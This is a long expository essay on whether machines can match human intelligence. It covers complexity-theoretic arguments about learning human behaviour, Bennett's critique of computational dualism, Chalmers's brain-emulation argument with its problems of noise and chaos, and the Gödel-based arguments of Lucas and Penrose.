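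Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this. Problems that complexity theorists call intractable, such as factoring huge numbers, are at least as hard for people as for computers. People are good at noticing patterns. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon to a hole, whereas large classes of algorithms try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. But a sceptic would also have to show that no efficient program could notice such patterns, and Aaronson thought proving this was far beyond existing mathematics.

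Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from the lookup table. They argue that a compact program able to hold the same conversation would really understand it, because a program can be that small only if it contains concepts and ways of reasoning. Aaronson found the argument extremely interesting but was reluctant to endorse it. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that, under certain conditions, complexity would also prevent scientists from ever explaining the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical.

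The mathematician Gil Kalai pointed out to Aaronson that a computer might be able to run a human-like program easily, but that finding the program might take an exponential amount of work.

### A proof that machines cannot learn to behave like people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say that they have proved something very close to Kalai's suggestion. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has an unlimited supply of perfect data about people. Each item pairs a situation, s, with something that a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia must use the data to find a program, A, that is no longer than a set limit and satisfies this condition:

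Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains the ones people might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, a random guess is right 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin, ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

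The other conditions are generous too. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and needs only a small chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is a kind of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists, and they allow that the program may run quickly. So they agree with defenders of the threshold claim on most points and dispute only whether anyone could find the program by learning from data.

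Their proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. The solver knows in advance that one of these is true and must say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could give it samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. The solver would run the method several times and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat guessing, the first case would be true, and if not, the second. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. They infer that any AI built in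 the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind and will be at best a "decoy". Better hardware would not help much, because the resources needed would grow astronomically as situations became more complex.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof goes wrong when it switches from people to the puzzle, because it uses one symbol for two different things. In the story about Dr Ingenia, the symbol stands for the pattern of human behaviour, but in the mathematics it stands for any pattern that a computer can efficiently produce samples from. The proof shows that no method can quickly learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already believed. But human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. For example, a chess player's moves have to follow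 the rules of chess.

Nothing in the proof's mathematics depends on the data being about people, so if the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that no machine could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Neural networks learned to do this years ago. The proof would even show that no machine could learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivially easy.

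Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow instructions, so perhaps human behaviour includes the results of every possible algorithm, some of which are impossible to learn. He replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They often use pencil and paper, and learning may become easier if the data include their written steps. Leaving out those steps can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, no learner could predict messages encoded with a secret random key, but that failure is not evidence about intelligence.

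These objections defeat the proof as it stands, but a better proof might still be possible. Guerzhoy himself acknowledges that the objections don't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. In 2026 van Rooij repeated the conclusion in Radboud University's announcement *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that AI companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition however much they spend. The announcement doesn't address Guerzhoy's objections.

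Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Arguments that human-like minds are intractable to produce depend on unproved assumptions, notably P ≠ NP, roughly the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. But physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing them is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a strong reply to the claim that no feasible process could produce a human-like mind. It is weaker against van Rooij's narrower claim about learning from examples of behaviour, because evolution had no such examples and worked through survival and reproduction over billions of years.

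Even a valid proof would not settle whether machines can be intelligent in McCarthy's sense. Dr Ingenia has to match what people do, but a machine can achieve goals in its own way, as the chess programs of McCarthy's day did.

### Software and the machine that interprets it

Computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett objects to the threshold claim on different grounds. The claim treats intelligence as a property of the program, which the computer merely runs. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) calls this computational dualism and compares it to Descartes's belief that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland, with software in place of the mind and hardware in place of the body. In his view, software is only a state of the hardware, so it has no behaviour of its own that could be intelligent or unintelligent.

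He writes the relationship as f<sub>3</sub>(f<sub>2</sub>(f<sub>1</sub>)), where f<sub>1</sub> is the program, f<sub>2</sub> is the interpreter that turns it into action, and f<sub>3</sub> is the world in which the action succeeds or fails. The same string of symbols could play chess on one interpreter and produce nonsense on another. A claim about how well f<sub>1</sub> performs is therefore incomplete unless it specifies f<sub>2</sub>.

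His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed around Solomonoff's method of prediction. AIXI prefers explanations that are short when written as programs, and a program's length depends on the universal machine it is written for. If AIXI only has to predict a sequence, the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. The choice can matter more when AIXI also has to act. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of machine make AIXI start out almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will bring permanent disaster, so it never departs from the routine and never discovers its mistake. They concluded that their result "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI", which researchers had regarded as an upper limit on intelligence.

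The example shows that programs cannot be ranked by intelligence independently of the machine. It weakens the threshold claim less than Bennett suggests, because the claim already allows each machine to have its own suitable program. Linux gives the same results on a real MIPS processor and on the imitation that Grinberg's 4004 runs, since the added interpreter makes up for the difference between the chips. Bennett's argument is stronger for systems that have to act in the world, because the 4004 still responds too late for most purposes. Whether such a system succeeds depends on the program, the chip and the time available to respond, taken together.

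Bennett also holds that thinking extends into the environment, so a person who solves a problem on paper is thinking partly with the paper. If that is right, Egan's patient reader and very large notebook form a single, slow thinking system. Bennett expects real limits of this kind to make AGI safer but less capable than people have predicted.

### Hard problems in practice

If many of the problems that an intelligent system faces are intractable, it might seem that no machine could become much more capable than people. The technologist Ramez Naam made a similar argument against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be about 70 per cent as intelligent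 as the AI that designed it, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such arguments misuse complexity theory. When theorists call a problem intractable, they usually mean that no known method finds a perfect solution quickly in every case. A useful system rarely needs such a method. It can tolerate a small risk of error, give an answer close to the best, or use a method that suits the cases it handles.

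Deutsch used the travelling-salesman problem as an example of a practical limit. In the worst case, the time that known methods need to find the shortest route rises extremely fast as the number of cities grows. Yet programmers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also intractable in the theorists' sense, but computers beat the best human players at both. Engineers can sometimes make the problem itself easier, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

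Gwern gives other reasons why a machine might outperform people even if both face the same theoretical limits. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as one program being a thousand times faster than another at every problem size, but a difference like that could be decisive in a race. An AI may also be able to use more computers, whereas Naam's calculation assumes that its resources stay fixed. And a small advantage at each task can add up to a large one over time.

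Gwern's argument is a good answer to Naam and to anyone who infers from worst-case results that capable AI is impossible. But it doesn't show that hardware is unimportant, because two of its reasons, constant factors and extra computers, are largely about hardware. Specialised chips and careful use of a computer's fastest memory can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. Gwern also points out that a lack of time would limit how much people could understand of what an AI does. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might come to understand human civilisation, but real ants die of old age long before they could begin.

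## The view that the brain is a machine and can be reproduced

Limits on time and memory can't make human-level intelligence physically impossible, because brains already work within them. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and answers questions in real time. Proponents of duplication start from this fact and argue that if engineers made parts that did the same jobs as the brain's cells and connected them in the same way, the result should do what a brain does.

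### From McCulloch and Pitts to Moravec

*Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022) identifies the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes as a forerunner of this idea because he remarked that reasoning is computation. Hobbes could not explain how living tissue might compute, but McCulloch and Pitts offered an explanation in 1943. Their model neuron fires at one tick of a clock if enough of its inputs fired at the previous tick and no inhibitory input did. A neuron with two inputs computes AND if both must fire to trigger it, and OR if one is enough. Inhibitory inputs supply NOT. Networks of these neurons can compute any finite formula built from AND, OR and NOT, and McCulloch and Pitts added that a network with a tape could compute whatever a Turing machine can.

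Their result covers a brain made of such cells. Real neurons have no shared clock, and the signals between them vary in strength, so the result applies to real brains only if those differences don't matter.

Around 1947, Turing wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby about the ACE, a computer he was designing, and said that modelling the brain interested him more than practical computing did (quoted in Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023, *Turing's Wager?*). He thought the brain might work by growing new axons and dendrites. A computer can't do that, but a program could keep a record of the connections and change the record while the computer's wiring stayed the same.

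In 1950 Turing compared the mind to an onion. We find a mental operation that we can explain mechanically, and peel it off as not belonging to the "real" mind. Then we find another underneath. If we eventually reach a skin with nothing inside it, the whole mind is mechanical. Turing called this a recitation "tending to produce belief" and didn't claim that it proved anything.

Turing argued for this view in a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said a digital computer can imitate any machine of a very wide class, so if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He noted that this assumes the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum indeterminacy. It also assumes the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing guessed that it would have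 to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, though no more complicated in design. The extra complication would all be in the program, which he admitted nobody knew how to write.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a severe critic of AI, accepted much of this in 1972. He saw every reason to suppose that the nervous system obeys physics and chemistry, so he reasoned that some physical device ought to be able to reproduce its behaviour, perhaps an analogue computer made of salt solutions. Given enough memory and time, a digital computer could then solve the equations describing that device.

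Dreyfus denied that this helped AI researchers, who wanted rules that lead from facts about the world to intelligent actions, not solutions to equations about salt. The planets obey laws without following rules, and people might do the same. Turing had drawn a similar line between rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, and laws of behaviour, such as squeaking when pinched. He thought people could be governed by laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct. Dreyfus replied that laws governing the body's atoms needn't yield any laws at the level of what people mean and do. He was right, but this doesn't refute the duplication claim, since a copy of the brain needs only the physical laws. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace the split between these two projects to the early 1950s.

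In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined how a brain could be reproduced one layer at a time. A robot surgeon measures a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program to do the same job, checks the program against the living tissue, and then replaces the tissue with the program before moving to the next layer. The surgeon needs an accurate description of each layer but no theory of the whole mind.

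### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. In the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate it.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
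4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops us.

Step 1 requires only that the brain be a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the heart and the liver seem to be. It doesn't require the brain to be digital or to run a program. J. R. Lucas rejected this step in 1961, arguing from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Chalmers takes more seriously the dualist objection that something nonphysical helps to steer the brain. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Dualism alone wouldn't rule out reproducing the brain, because engineers might find a way to imitate the nonphysical part too.

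The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Chalmers supports in two ways. First, if computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, they can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This is essentially the physical Church–Turing thesis. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) also rely on the thesis in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report on what copying a human brain would take, but they warn that it doesn't make the computation feasible. Second, science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This is an extrapolation from past progress, which could stop.

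Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that experts forecast emulation of a human brain in the mid-2040s at the earliest, assuming that AGI doesn't arrive first and speed up the work. Those forecasts are mostly for running the brain for a few seconds. The duplication claim doesn't depend on a date, so it could be true even if step 2 is wrong about the timing.

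Step 3 is nearly true by definition. Chalmers counts something as an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, and for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Objections from philosophers such as Searle and Block, who deny that the copy would have a mind, therefore don't affect this step. The problem of deadlines remains, because Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so even an extremely slow emulation would count as intelligent.

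The copy doesn't have to be of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. The first kind is easier to make and is enough for step 3, though it may need years of upbringing before it can do much.

Between steps 3 and 4, Chalmers makes exceptions for disasters, people deciding they don't want AI, and active attempts to prevent it, none of which is relevant to whether a brain can be copied.

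### A device or a digital computer

People often confuse the conclusion that some engineered device could do what a brain does with the conclusion that a digital computer could.

Taken literally, the claim that a device could duplicate a brain is almost too easy to satisfy. Turing noted in 1950 that biologists might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, but he declined to call that constructing a thinking machine. An atom-for-atom copy of a brain would presumably work too. The more interesting claim is that a device made of different parts could duplicate a brain. This requires that each part matter only for its effect on the others, and that engineers be able to make something else with the same effect. The claim doesn't rest on any of the Church–Turing theses, but some opponents reply that certain brain functions depend on living material.

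Chalmers uses the emulation argument to answer several critics. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can simulate. Penrose still regards those processes as physical, so engineers might build a machine that exploits them. The machine wouldn't be a computer in the ordinary sense, but the emulation argument doesn't require one.

The claim that a digital computer could reproduce the brain needs an extra premise, which the physical Church–Turing thesis would supply. If the thesis is true, a computer could simulate whatever device turned out to work. Turing's 1951 talk added a condition that is easier to meet. A computer can replace a machine that takes in data and gives out results, but not a bulldozer or a steam engine, whose job is to move things. Most of a brain's output is signals to muscles, which a computer could also send if engineers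 connected it to a body.

The argument would also work with the weaker premise that a computer can approximate the aspects of a brain that affect behaviour, even if it can't simulate every aspect of a brain or every physical system. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that everything in the brain is computable or that whatever isn't makes no relevant difference to what the brain does. They also assume scale separation, meaning that the brain's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on exactly what its parts are doing below some level of detail.

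Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which light and atoms interact in complicated ways, but a few equations for the overall beam predict how it grows and fades. The logic of a computer chip is likewise separate from the motion of individual electrons. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so a model that leaves out the small swirls gets the large ones wrong. Nobody has shown which kind of system the brain is. Experimenters have altered an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron, so the cut-off below which detail can be ignored can't be very coarse. But a neuron contains an enormous number of molecules, and the cut-off could lie at many levels between the two. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no cut-off.

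Dreyfus suspected that simulating the brain from the laws of physics might violate those laws. He cited Hans Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second per gram. A brain has roughly 10<sup>26</sup> atoms. To follow each of them as a simple moving particle, a computer might have to update all their positions 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, which makes 10<sup>41</sup> updates. Even at a million bits per update, this is only about 1/3,000 of Bremermann's limit for a computer with the mass of a brain. No machine that anyone knows how to build comes close to this speed, so in practice the claim about a digital computer depends on finding a much higher cut-off in the level of detail. A full quantum description of every particle would need far more computation, because its size grows exponentially with the number of particles.

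### Continuity, noise and chaos

Brains differ from digital computers in some ways that seem to rule out a digital copy. Their voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly, they are noisy, and small disturbances in them can grow. Turing accepted in 1950 that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine" (a machine that jumps between separate states), and that a small error in estimating the size of one impulse might make a large difference to the size of the next.

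He answered with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which represents numbers by quantities that vary smoothly, such as the turning of shafts. If someone asks it for the value of pi, it gives an answer that is slightly off, and no digital computer could predict exactly which one. The computer can still give the right sort of answer. Turing suggested choosing at random from five values:

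| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

An interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The reply works well for the imitation game, where an answer only has to be typical. But it depends on the programmer knowing the right probabilities, which are easy to work out for pi but hard for a person's opinions.

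The continuity of brain signals, by itself, mostly means that a digital computer has to round them. A neuron's voltage moves over a range of about 100 millivolts. With 16 binary digits, a computer can divide that range into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts, and each further digit halves the step. Random fluctuations in a real neuron are much larger than these steps, so the neuron could not reliably use the detail lost in rounding.

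Brains may also depend on noise. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, objects that Sandberg and Bostrom play down both noise and analogue computation. Noise can be useful. Suppose a cell fires when its input reaches 10, and a faint signal raises the input only to 9. Without noise, the cell never responds. If random fluctuations add or subtract up to 2, the cell sometimes fires when the signal is present and stays silent when it is absent, so noise makes the signal detectable. A copy without the noise would be a bad one, but a programmer can add noise, either from a list of random-looking numbers or, as Turing proposed in 1951, from something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Modellers must therefore measure the brain's noise rather than leave it out.

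Chaos looks more serious. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change everything, and even three connected neurons can behave this way. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict definition on which a chaotic brain can't be simulated. They describe a system by a rule for its next state and a rule for its output:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the state, I the input and O the output. A second system simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and always gives the same outputs within some tolerance. A chaotic system cannot be simulated in this sense because any error in the starting state eventually pushes the outputs outside the tolerance.

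They therefore suggest a softer test, which requires the copy's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. Even the brain would fail the strict test, because if someone returned it to exactly the same state and ran it again, noise would send it down a different path. A copy with errors smaller than the noise takes a path that the original might have taken.

A one-line formula shows how this works. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it with 4x(1 − x). Say that the system "fires" whenever x is above 0.75. The original starts at 0.300 and the copy at 0.301:

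| Step | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.942 |

By step 8 the two numbers are nearly unrelated, and at step 11 the copy fires and the original doesn't. But they are still the same kind of system. From almost any starting value, this formula fires on one third of its steps in the long run, and never twice in a row. If noise occasionally shifted the original's x by 0.001, two runs of the original would produce a table much like this one.

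Now suppose the copyist gets the formula wrong and uses 3.2 instead of 4. The copy soon settles into firing on every second step. It is no longer the same kind of system, even if its starting value matched exactly. So when copying a chaotic system, an error in the rules can matter far more than an error in the starting state.

The noise test also needs to consider whether a copy's errors all push the same way, because noise pushes in both directions and partly cancels out. If random errors change the strength of a synapse by 0.1 per cent a day, they typically add up to about 2 per cent over a year. An error of 0.1 per cent a day that always strengthens the synapse adds up to 44 per cent. So a copy might slowly turn into someone else even if each day's error were well below the brain's noise. Real brains have ways of limiting such drift, and a copy would need them too.

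### Turing's Wager

Another objection is that, although the brain follows rules, nobody could find them in a reasonable time. Andrew Thwaites and three colleagues put it forward in 2017 under the name "Turing's Wager". Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the program's outputs to predict its output for an untried number, and suggested that even a thousand years would be too short. The brain's calculations are far more complicated, so according to the wager they should take even longer to work out.

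Copeland and Proudfoot show that Turing never made this argument. He used the program to answer people who argued that human behaviour has no complete laws because nobody has found any. The program had rules, since he had written them, but an observer would fail to find them.

They also show the argument is invalid, whoever made it. Turing had broken German ciphers during the war, and they suggest that his program imitated a cipher machine, perhaps a version of the one British codebreakers called Tunny. The machine's designers would have worked hard to make it impossible to analyse. Nobody designed the brain to keep its workings secret, so a brain could be much more complicated than the program and still be easier to understand.

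The wager also assumes that investigators can see only inputs and outputs. The ten-wheel version of Tunny has 403 pins, each in one of two positions, which allows about 10<sup>121</sup> settings. Guessing the right one from coded messages would be hopeless, but anyone who opened the machine could read the pin positions in an afternoon. Brain emulation also relies on looking inside. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the plan as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and using the scan to build a software model.

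Looking inside a brain is harder than looking inside a cipher machine. A scan can show where a synapse is and how large it is, but the modeller also has to know how that type of synapse behaves. Researchers can learn this by experimenting on one type of cell at a time, which is a far smaller problem than guessing the rules of a whole brain from its behaviour. The work would still take a long time, though far less than a thousand years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects that preparing, slicing and scanning one human brain would take months, and that collecting the data on function would take months more unless simulations could replace most of the experiments.

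### Birds and aeroplanes

A last objection is that copying a brain would be a foolish way to make an intelligent machine. Engineers built airliners by learning how wings produce lift, not by copying birds feather by feather. A copied brain might work without teaching us anything about intelligence.

This may well be good advice for engineers. Chalmers himself points out that emulation is hard to improve on, because making an already accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But the claim that machines can duplicate brains is about what is possible, not which method is best. Birds were proof that something heavier than air could fly long before anyone understood lift, and a working copy of a bird would have flown too.

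Copying does not always require understanding. In his 1951 talk, Turing compared programming a computer to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly distinguish knowing what a piece of brain is for from knowing what its parts are and how they interact. An emulation mainly needs the second kind of knowledge, and the behaviour of the whole should follow from it.

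Proponents of brain emulation concede that it would require some understanding of how the brain works, and here the objection that we can't copy what we don't understand has some force. Someone who copies a bird without understanding flight doesn't know whether the colour of the feathers matters, or what to fix if the copy falls to the ground. Brain modellers face the same difficulty in deciding which of a neuron's thousands of kinds of molecules they can leave out. If they can't tell, they have to include more detail than necessary, which requires a larger computer.

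## The view that brains do things computers cannot reproduce

Some critics think that adding detail to a brain model would never be enough, but they reject different premises of the mechanist argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that the mind is a machine, while the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies only that a computer could simulate it. The biologist Johannes Jaeger and four colleagues deny that living things deal with the world by computing. The philosophers Rosa Cao, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Thagard doubt, for more practical reasons, that engineers could use other materials to make parts that do everything a neuron does.

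### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any such system F that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

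Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used this result against mechanism:

1. A machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence. The argument covers only machines that follow the rules of a formal system, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* goes too far when it says that, if Lucas is right, no one could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people.

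The third step is the weak one. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, a person must also know that F is consistent. This is hard even for short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published a system in 1893 that seemed sound to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it nine years later. A formal system that described a human brain would be far longer. If that system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including G. G would then be false, and anyone who claimed it was true would be wrong.

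Penrose tried to avoid the need to inspect the machine. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version. Suppose that a system F captures my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. Let F′ be F plus the assumption that I am F. F′ is sound too, so I know that its Gödel sentence is true, but F′ cannot prove that sentence. On the assumption that I am F, I have therefore established something that F′ could not, so I am not F.

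This argument depends entirely on the claim that I know I am sound. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A mechanist can accept this mathematics and conclude that people are machines that can't be certain of their own soundness. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but this hardly shows that the rest of us have a faculty that Lucas lacks.

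Defenders of the argument reply that mistakes and contradictions don't matter, because the argument is about what a mathematician could establish with unlimited time and every error corrected. But no such mathematician exists. Real mathematicians prove a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and for any finite list of theorems, there is a program that could print it. Even if the ideal mathematician could outdo every machine, it would not follow that any living brain does something a machine could not imitate.

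In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind could never solve. He preferred the first possibility, but knew that his theorem did not exclude the second. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees that Gödel's theorems alone do not refute mechanism, and offers general proofs that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments both fail. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse", which seems fair if it is meant as a proof.

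### Penrose and Hameroff's quantum proposal

Penrose has also proposed a physical process that could give the brain its supposed extra power. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a computer can calculate the probabilities that the theory predicts, although sometimes extremely slowly, and then choose outcomes at random using those probabilities. If the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, a digital copy might be hopelessly slow, but the physical Church–Turing thesis would still hold.

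Penrose therefore suggests new physics. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of being in one place and being in another. Penrose thinks that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one of its alternatives after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ / E<sub>G</sub>

where ħ is a constant of nature and E<sub>G</sub> is an energy that measures how differently the two arrangements of matter would bend space-time. The more mass is in two places at once, the sooner the collapse comes. The article *Penrose–Lucas argument* explains that on this theory the outcome is neither random nor the result of any algorithm. A "non-computable" influence in the finest structure of space-time selects it.

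Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that act as scaffolding and transport tracks inside cells. He and Penrose proposed that superpositions spread across the microtubules of many neurons and collapse together about every 25 milliseconds, in time with a known brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second.

The usual objection is decoherence, in which a superposition loses its quantum character by interacting with its surroundings. Engineers cool many quantum computers to near absolute zero for this reason, but the brain is warm and wet. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, which is 250 billion times too short. Hameroff and two colleagues challenged his assumptions in 2002 and calculated 10 to 100 microseconds. Even that is at least 250 times too short,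 though they thought ordered water around the microtubules might make superpositions last longer.

Recent experiments give the proposal some indirect support. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then had them breathe an anaesthetic. On average, the rats took 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright than they did without the drug. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but the drug also affects transport inside neurons, and the experimenters did not measure any quantum state. In the same year a group at Howard University shone ultraviolet light on microtubules at room temperature and found signs that many molecules were emitting light collectively, which is a quantum effect. Nobody has shown that neurons use this effect to process signals.

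An experiment has produced evidence against the physics in Penrose's argument. Physicists working deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy looked for the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts. In 2021 they reported finding less than predicted, which ruled out that version of the theory. Penrose's own proposal may survive because it doesn't specify a mechanism that would emit radiation.

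None of these experiments tests whether the outcomes are non-computable, which is the question that matters most here. It is hard to see what could test this, because a program can reproduce any finite list of outcomes. Because the Gödel argument is so weak, there is little independent reason to expect non-computable physics in the brain, and even if it were there, it would rule out only a digital copy.

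### Relevance and living agency

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use the term "relevance realization" for the ability to pick out what matters, and they believe every organism has it, even a bacterium. For example, a mouse crossing a kitchen at night senses far more than it can use. The hum of the refrigerator, a smell of bread and a shadow under the table might each matter or not, and the mouse has no list of which ones do.

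They build on the statistician Leonard Savage's contrast between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem is well defined. In a large world, clues are scarce and ambiguous, and new situations keep arising. They argue that an algorithm works in a small world by definition, because its rules settle in advance what can count as a problem. An organism lives in a large world and has to turn a vague problem into a definite one before it can apply any rule.

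Jaeger and colleagues argue that adding a rule for relevance would not solve this, because what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals. Organisms have goals of their own because they must keep rebuilding their bodies or die, while a machine has only the goals somebody gives it. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it also keep changing one another, so nobody could write down all the possibilities beforehand. They conclude that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. This conclusion contradicts the second line of the argument for the threshold claim, that intelligence is a matter of computing.

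Bacteria are an awkward example for people who hold this view. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith describes how *E. coli* finds food. The bacterium compares the chemicals around it now with those of a few seconds ago. It swims straight on if conditions are improving, and tumbles and sets off in a random direction if they are getting worse. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines of code. The code wouldn't explain why food is good for the bacterium, which depends on its metabolism and evolutionary history, but a simulated bacterium could swim in the right way without that explanation.

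A more general reply is that a computer may be able to simulate a process that is not itself a computation. Planets follow no rules, as Dreyfus noted, yet astronomers use computers to predict their positions. Jaeger and colleagues also draw this distinction, and accuse people who think the brain is literally a computer of confusing a model with the thing it models. An online review of their paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, similarly states that the school of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen does not deny that a computer can simulate life.

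Jaeger and colleagues may be right about what the mouse is doing, but a computer might still reproduce it. A program that simulated every molecule in the mouse and the kitchen would not need a list of relevant things. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true of mice, the mouse's choices would follow from the behaviour of the simulated molecules. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that thesis, partly because physical processes are generally not made of separate steps and, unlike algorithms, are rarely deterministic. But a digital computer can mostly overcome this by rounding finely and adding noise.

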